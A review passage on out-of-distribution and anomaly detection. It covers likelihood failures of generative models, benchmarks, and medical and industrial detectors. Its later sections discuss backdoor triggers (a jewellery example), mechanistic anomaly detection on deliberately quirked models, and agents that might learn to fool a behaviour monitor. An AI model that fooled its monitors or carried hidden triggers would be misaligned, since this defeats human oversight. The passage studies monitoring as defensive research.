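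A generative model of the data would allow assumptions that are easier to test, but Amodei and his co-authors warned that generative approaches are "even more fragile" than classifiers when the model cannot represent the true distribution. Their evidence came from learning with few labels, where maximising likelihood had sometimes produced poor classifiers, so they did not predict that models would assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data. They suggested that very expressive models, such as large neural networks, might reduce the problem, but the models that failed in 2018 were expressive networks with good test likelihoods.

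Unsupervised risk estimation estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled data without modelling the inputs in full. It could work even if the new data looked completely different from the training data, because the estimated error rate would only need to be high in that case.

When Nalisnick and colleagues reported the reversal, they gave filtering a classifier's inputs as the safety application and advised caution about using these models in unprotected public-facing systems. Ren and colleagues, who also reported it, cited the 2016 agenda and called for more realistic tests. The same filter design was still in use for medical scans in 2023, when *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, by Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues, described pipelines that withhold low-likelihood inputs from the predictive model.

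### What a reversed filter lets through

In Ren and colleagues' tests of PixelCNN++, a likelihood filter set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted nearly every SVHN image. At the same setting, a filter based on the background likelihood ratio accepted 6.2% of the SVHN images, although this figure varied a lot between training runs.

Suppose a system receives a million images a day and 1% of them are house numbers:

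| Filter | Photographs accepted | House numbers accepted | House numbers as a share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1.00% |
| Random rejection of 20% | 792,000 | 8,000 | 1.00% |
| Likelihood | 792,000 | 10,000 | 1.25% |
| Background ratio | 792,000 | 620 | 0.08% |

The likelihood filter leaves the classifier with a higher proportion of unfamiliar images than no filter at all. Nearly all of the 198,000 images it rejects are ordinary photographs, so people who review the rejected images would soon learn to ignore the alarm. (Ren and colleagues do not state which dataset counts as positive. If it is SVHN, the same figure means that catching 80% of the house numbers would require rejecting practically every photograph.)

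Averaging the scores of several frames or models reduces a detector's random errors, but it does not help when every score is wrong in the same direction, as with the five Glow models of 2018.

The most worrying case for a safety filter is a broken sensor. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave a flat grey image a far higher likelihood than real photographs, and random noise a far lower one. A filter that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore catch a camera that produced static, but it would accept the image from a covered lens and score it higher than real scenes. Lower contrast and blur also raise likelihood, so the score would rise as a lens fogged over. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that constant images still had the highest likelihood under a newer kind of flow.

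Sound models can have the same weakness. *Problems using deep generative models for probabilistic audio source separation* (2020) describes flows trained on four simple waveforms. The models of sine, sawtooth and triangle waves gave a high likelihood to silence, which is what a dead microphone would record. The square-wave model gave it a very low likelihood, probably because a square wave never takes the value zero. Further training with added noise made silence less likely under two models and more likely under the other two.

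An engineer can catch a completely blank frame by checking whether its pixels vary. A two-sided test such as typicality would also catch it, since its score is 2.8 BPD away from the training average. Partial failures are harder to catch because they can bring an image's score closer to the average. For example, if fog reduced the contrast of a complicated photograph that normally scores 4.5 BPD, its score would first move towards the average, making the photograph look more typical.

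### Benchmarks and classifier-based detectors

Most later detectors start from a trained classifier and use its outputs or internal features. Researchers also changed how they test detectors. *OpenOOD* (2022) introduced nine shared benchmarks, and those for OOD detection separate near from far OOD data. It found that methods applied to an already trained classifier generally did no worse than methods that require special training.

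Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the comparison to about 40 methods and to ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they put SVHN and MNIST in the far group, which they also call easy, and CIFAR-100 in the near group. They removed overlapping images and tuned each detector on OOD classes that did not appear in the final test. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
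|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours among features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH sets a classifier's smaller activations to zero and rescales the rest. It was among the best methods on ImageNet but among the worst on CIFAR-10, and no method was best on every benchmark. None of the detectors in the main comparison uses the likelihood from a pixel model.

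The benchmark also changed what counts as OOD. Jingyang Zhang and colleagues define OOD data by inputs and labels together, so an image is OOD if its correct label is not one of the classifier's classes. A blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector should accept it if "dog" is one of those classes. A detector that rejects everything unusual gets such images wrong even if its density model is perfect. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled images to the in-distribution test data, every current approach had serious difficulty.

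OpenOOD remains a standard test. Genç (2026) used it in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* to compare four ways of training a classifier. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls near-OOD detection the hardest case and the most relevant to safety, and describes near-OOD tests that relabel one of the training classes as OOD. In these tests, the data used to fit the detector already contain the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the score may reflect this leak rather than the detector's quality.

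### Factories, robots and hospitals

Density models remained in use in industrial inspection, where engineers have many pictures of good parts and few of defects. *Unraveling False Positives in Unsupervised Defect Detection Models* explains that the flows used there usually model features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* names DifferNet as one of the first such systems. CFLOW, a later system, models features at several scales, and FastFlow preserves the features' positions in the image.

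Flows trained on classifier features can still miss out-of-distribution data. In *Making the Flow Glow*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2024) trained flows on features from an ImageNet classifier and set the threshold to reject 5% of in-distribution images. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 rejected 99.5% of CelebA faces but only 41.5% of SVHN images. One trained on SVHN rejected 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

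They also ask what a system should do after it detects an unfamiliar input. A self-driving car that discards unfamiliar images might hit someone if it keeps driving, and might cause an accident by blocking traffic if it stops. Their robot instead adjusts seven camera settings, such as exposure and gain, until the flow scores the image as more familiar. The search uses the flow's gradients in the regions where the robot detects objects. In a dark room with a bright lamp pointed at the camera, this led to 60% more correct detections than the next best method. The approach depends on a sensible score, because a robot that maximised pixel likelihood would probably choose settings that made the picture flat.

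Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) report figures for raw likelihood on six collections of medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. Near-OOD images came from the same collection as the training data but showed conditions or classes left out of training, and far-OOD images came from the other collections.

| Score | Near, average AUROC | Far, average AUROC | Far, Covid-19 collection |
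|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.563 | 0.354 | 0.090 |
| Flow typicality | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.573 |
| Diffusion path | 0.833 | 0.937 | 0.707 |

Glow did worse on the far-OOD images, which should be easier to detect. After training on the Covid-19 collection, it usually assigned higher likelihoods to images from unrelated collections than to new images from that collection. The typicality score in the second row also comes from a flow, but uses the slope of the log-likelihood instead of its value. The diffusion score, which resembles DiffPath's, needs suitable training data. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of only 0.456 on near-OOD pneumonia images.

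Other medical researchers model features instead of pixels. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) chose features because pixel densities often capture low-level statistics. Their flow works alongside an existing classifier without changing it, which is useful when regulators have approved a specific version of the classifier. With abdominal CT scans as the training data, the AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.881 for the best of ten other methods. Images from very different sources, such as skin and retina photographs, gave a perfect AUROC. The near-OOD average was 0.902, although chest X-rays in that group scored 0.979 and 0.990, so CT scans from other angles must have been much harder.

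On brain scans, the average fell to 0.846. The OOD scans included children's tumours, other diseases and artificial scanner faults. Ordinary scans from a second hospital counted as in-distribution, since a detector that rejected scans from every new hospital would be of little clinical use.

Detectors have long been weak on out-of-distribution images that are close to the training data. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that popular detectors missed such images in tests on chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue slides, despite good results on more distant images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of medical benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD*. Some work still corrects the likelihood instead of replacing it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) applies likelihood regret to three-dimensional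 scans because likelihood alone is misleading.

### Anomaly detection in later agendas

Safety researchers kept working on anomaly detection after they moved away from density models. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put it under "Monitoring" and compared its users to the operators of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. Detectors should warn users of hazards, with few enough false alarms that they keep paying attention. They should also flag new kinds of misuse, since malicious users have a reason to avoid familiar methods.

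Hendrycks and his co-authors say the central difficulty in anomaly detection is learning representations that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. They do not propose density estimation as a solution. As a symptom of the difficulty, they mention that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise new kinds of random noise. Pixel density models easily detect much random noise but fail to flag blank images, so the two approaches fail in partly opposite ways.

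*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives anomaly detection its top rating for importance and middle ratings for neglectedness and tractability, though it calls these rough estimates. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety issues.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) proposes detecting anomalies in the behaviour of AI agents that pursue a flawed measure of success and may suddenly start behaving badly as they become more capable. If training also rewards an agent for satisfying the detector, the agent may learn to fool it. A likelihood score would be a poor choice of detector in that case because simple or repetitive behaviour could score highly.

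### Whether an output arose for the usual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks at the process inside a model and tries to flag outputs that the model produced for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can describe those reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to Paul Christiano in 2022.

Hendrycks and his co-authors give an example of a failure it might catch. An attacker has trained a face recognition system to open a door for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. A photograph of a stranger wearing it may look ordinary, so a density model is unlikely to reject it, but the system opens the door because of the jewellery instead of the face. Conversely, an employee photographed in strange lighting may look unfamiliar even though the system recognises the face in the normal way.

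*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) states the task formally. A defender receives a trained network and a trusted set of examples on which it behaves normally, but knows nothing about how it was trained. For each new input, the defender has to decide whether the output comes from mechanisms that also operate on the trusted set. The method compares inputs using influence functions, which estimate how giving one example slightly more weight in training would change the loss on another. In the standard form,

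influence(xᵢ, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Suppose a toy network has one parameter for faces and one for jewellery, and H is the identity matrix. If two trusted photographs both have the gradient (2, 0), the size of their influence on each other is 4. If the attacker's photograph has the gradient (0.1, 3), the size of a trusted photograph's influence on it is 0.2, which suggests that the output for the attacker's photograph depends on a different part of the network.

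Real networks do not divide neatly into separate mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that current tools can identify active features but not the mechanisms that produce them, so mechanistic anomaly detection needs better ways to divide a network into parts. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models deliberately trained to have quirks. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks. They think the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones. These detectors still measure distance from trusted data, so they also depend on choosing the right features.

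### A faulty score or the wrong question

One reading of the finding is that researchers used a bad score and have since found better ones. *Generative model-enhanced human motion prediction* acknowledges the failures but still calls deep generative models "a prime candidate for anomaly detection". The results partly support this reading, since background models and typicality scores corrected much of the failure in several tests.

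The other reading of the finding is that a safety monitor should not test whether an input is unlike the training data. Li and colleagues argued this for OOD detection generally in 2025. In language models, for example, a perplexity filter lets through a harmful request in plain English, and a detector trained on film reviews flags business reviews that the classifier handles well. An operator needs to know whether the system is about to make a mistake, which is closer to the unsupervised risk estimation that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016.

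Whether unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign depends on the hazard. It makes sense for a covered lens or the wrong type of scan, and the fault in 2018 was in how researchers measured it. A better density model would not help in the case of the stranger with the jewellery, because the photograph is ordinary.
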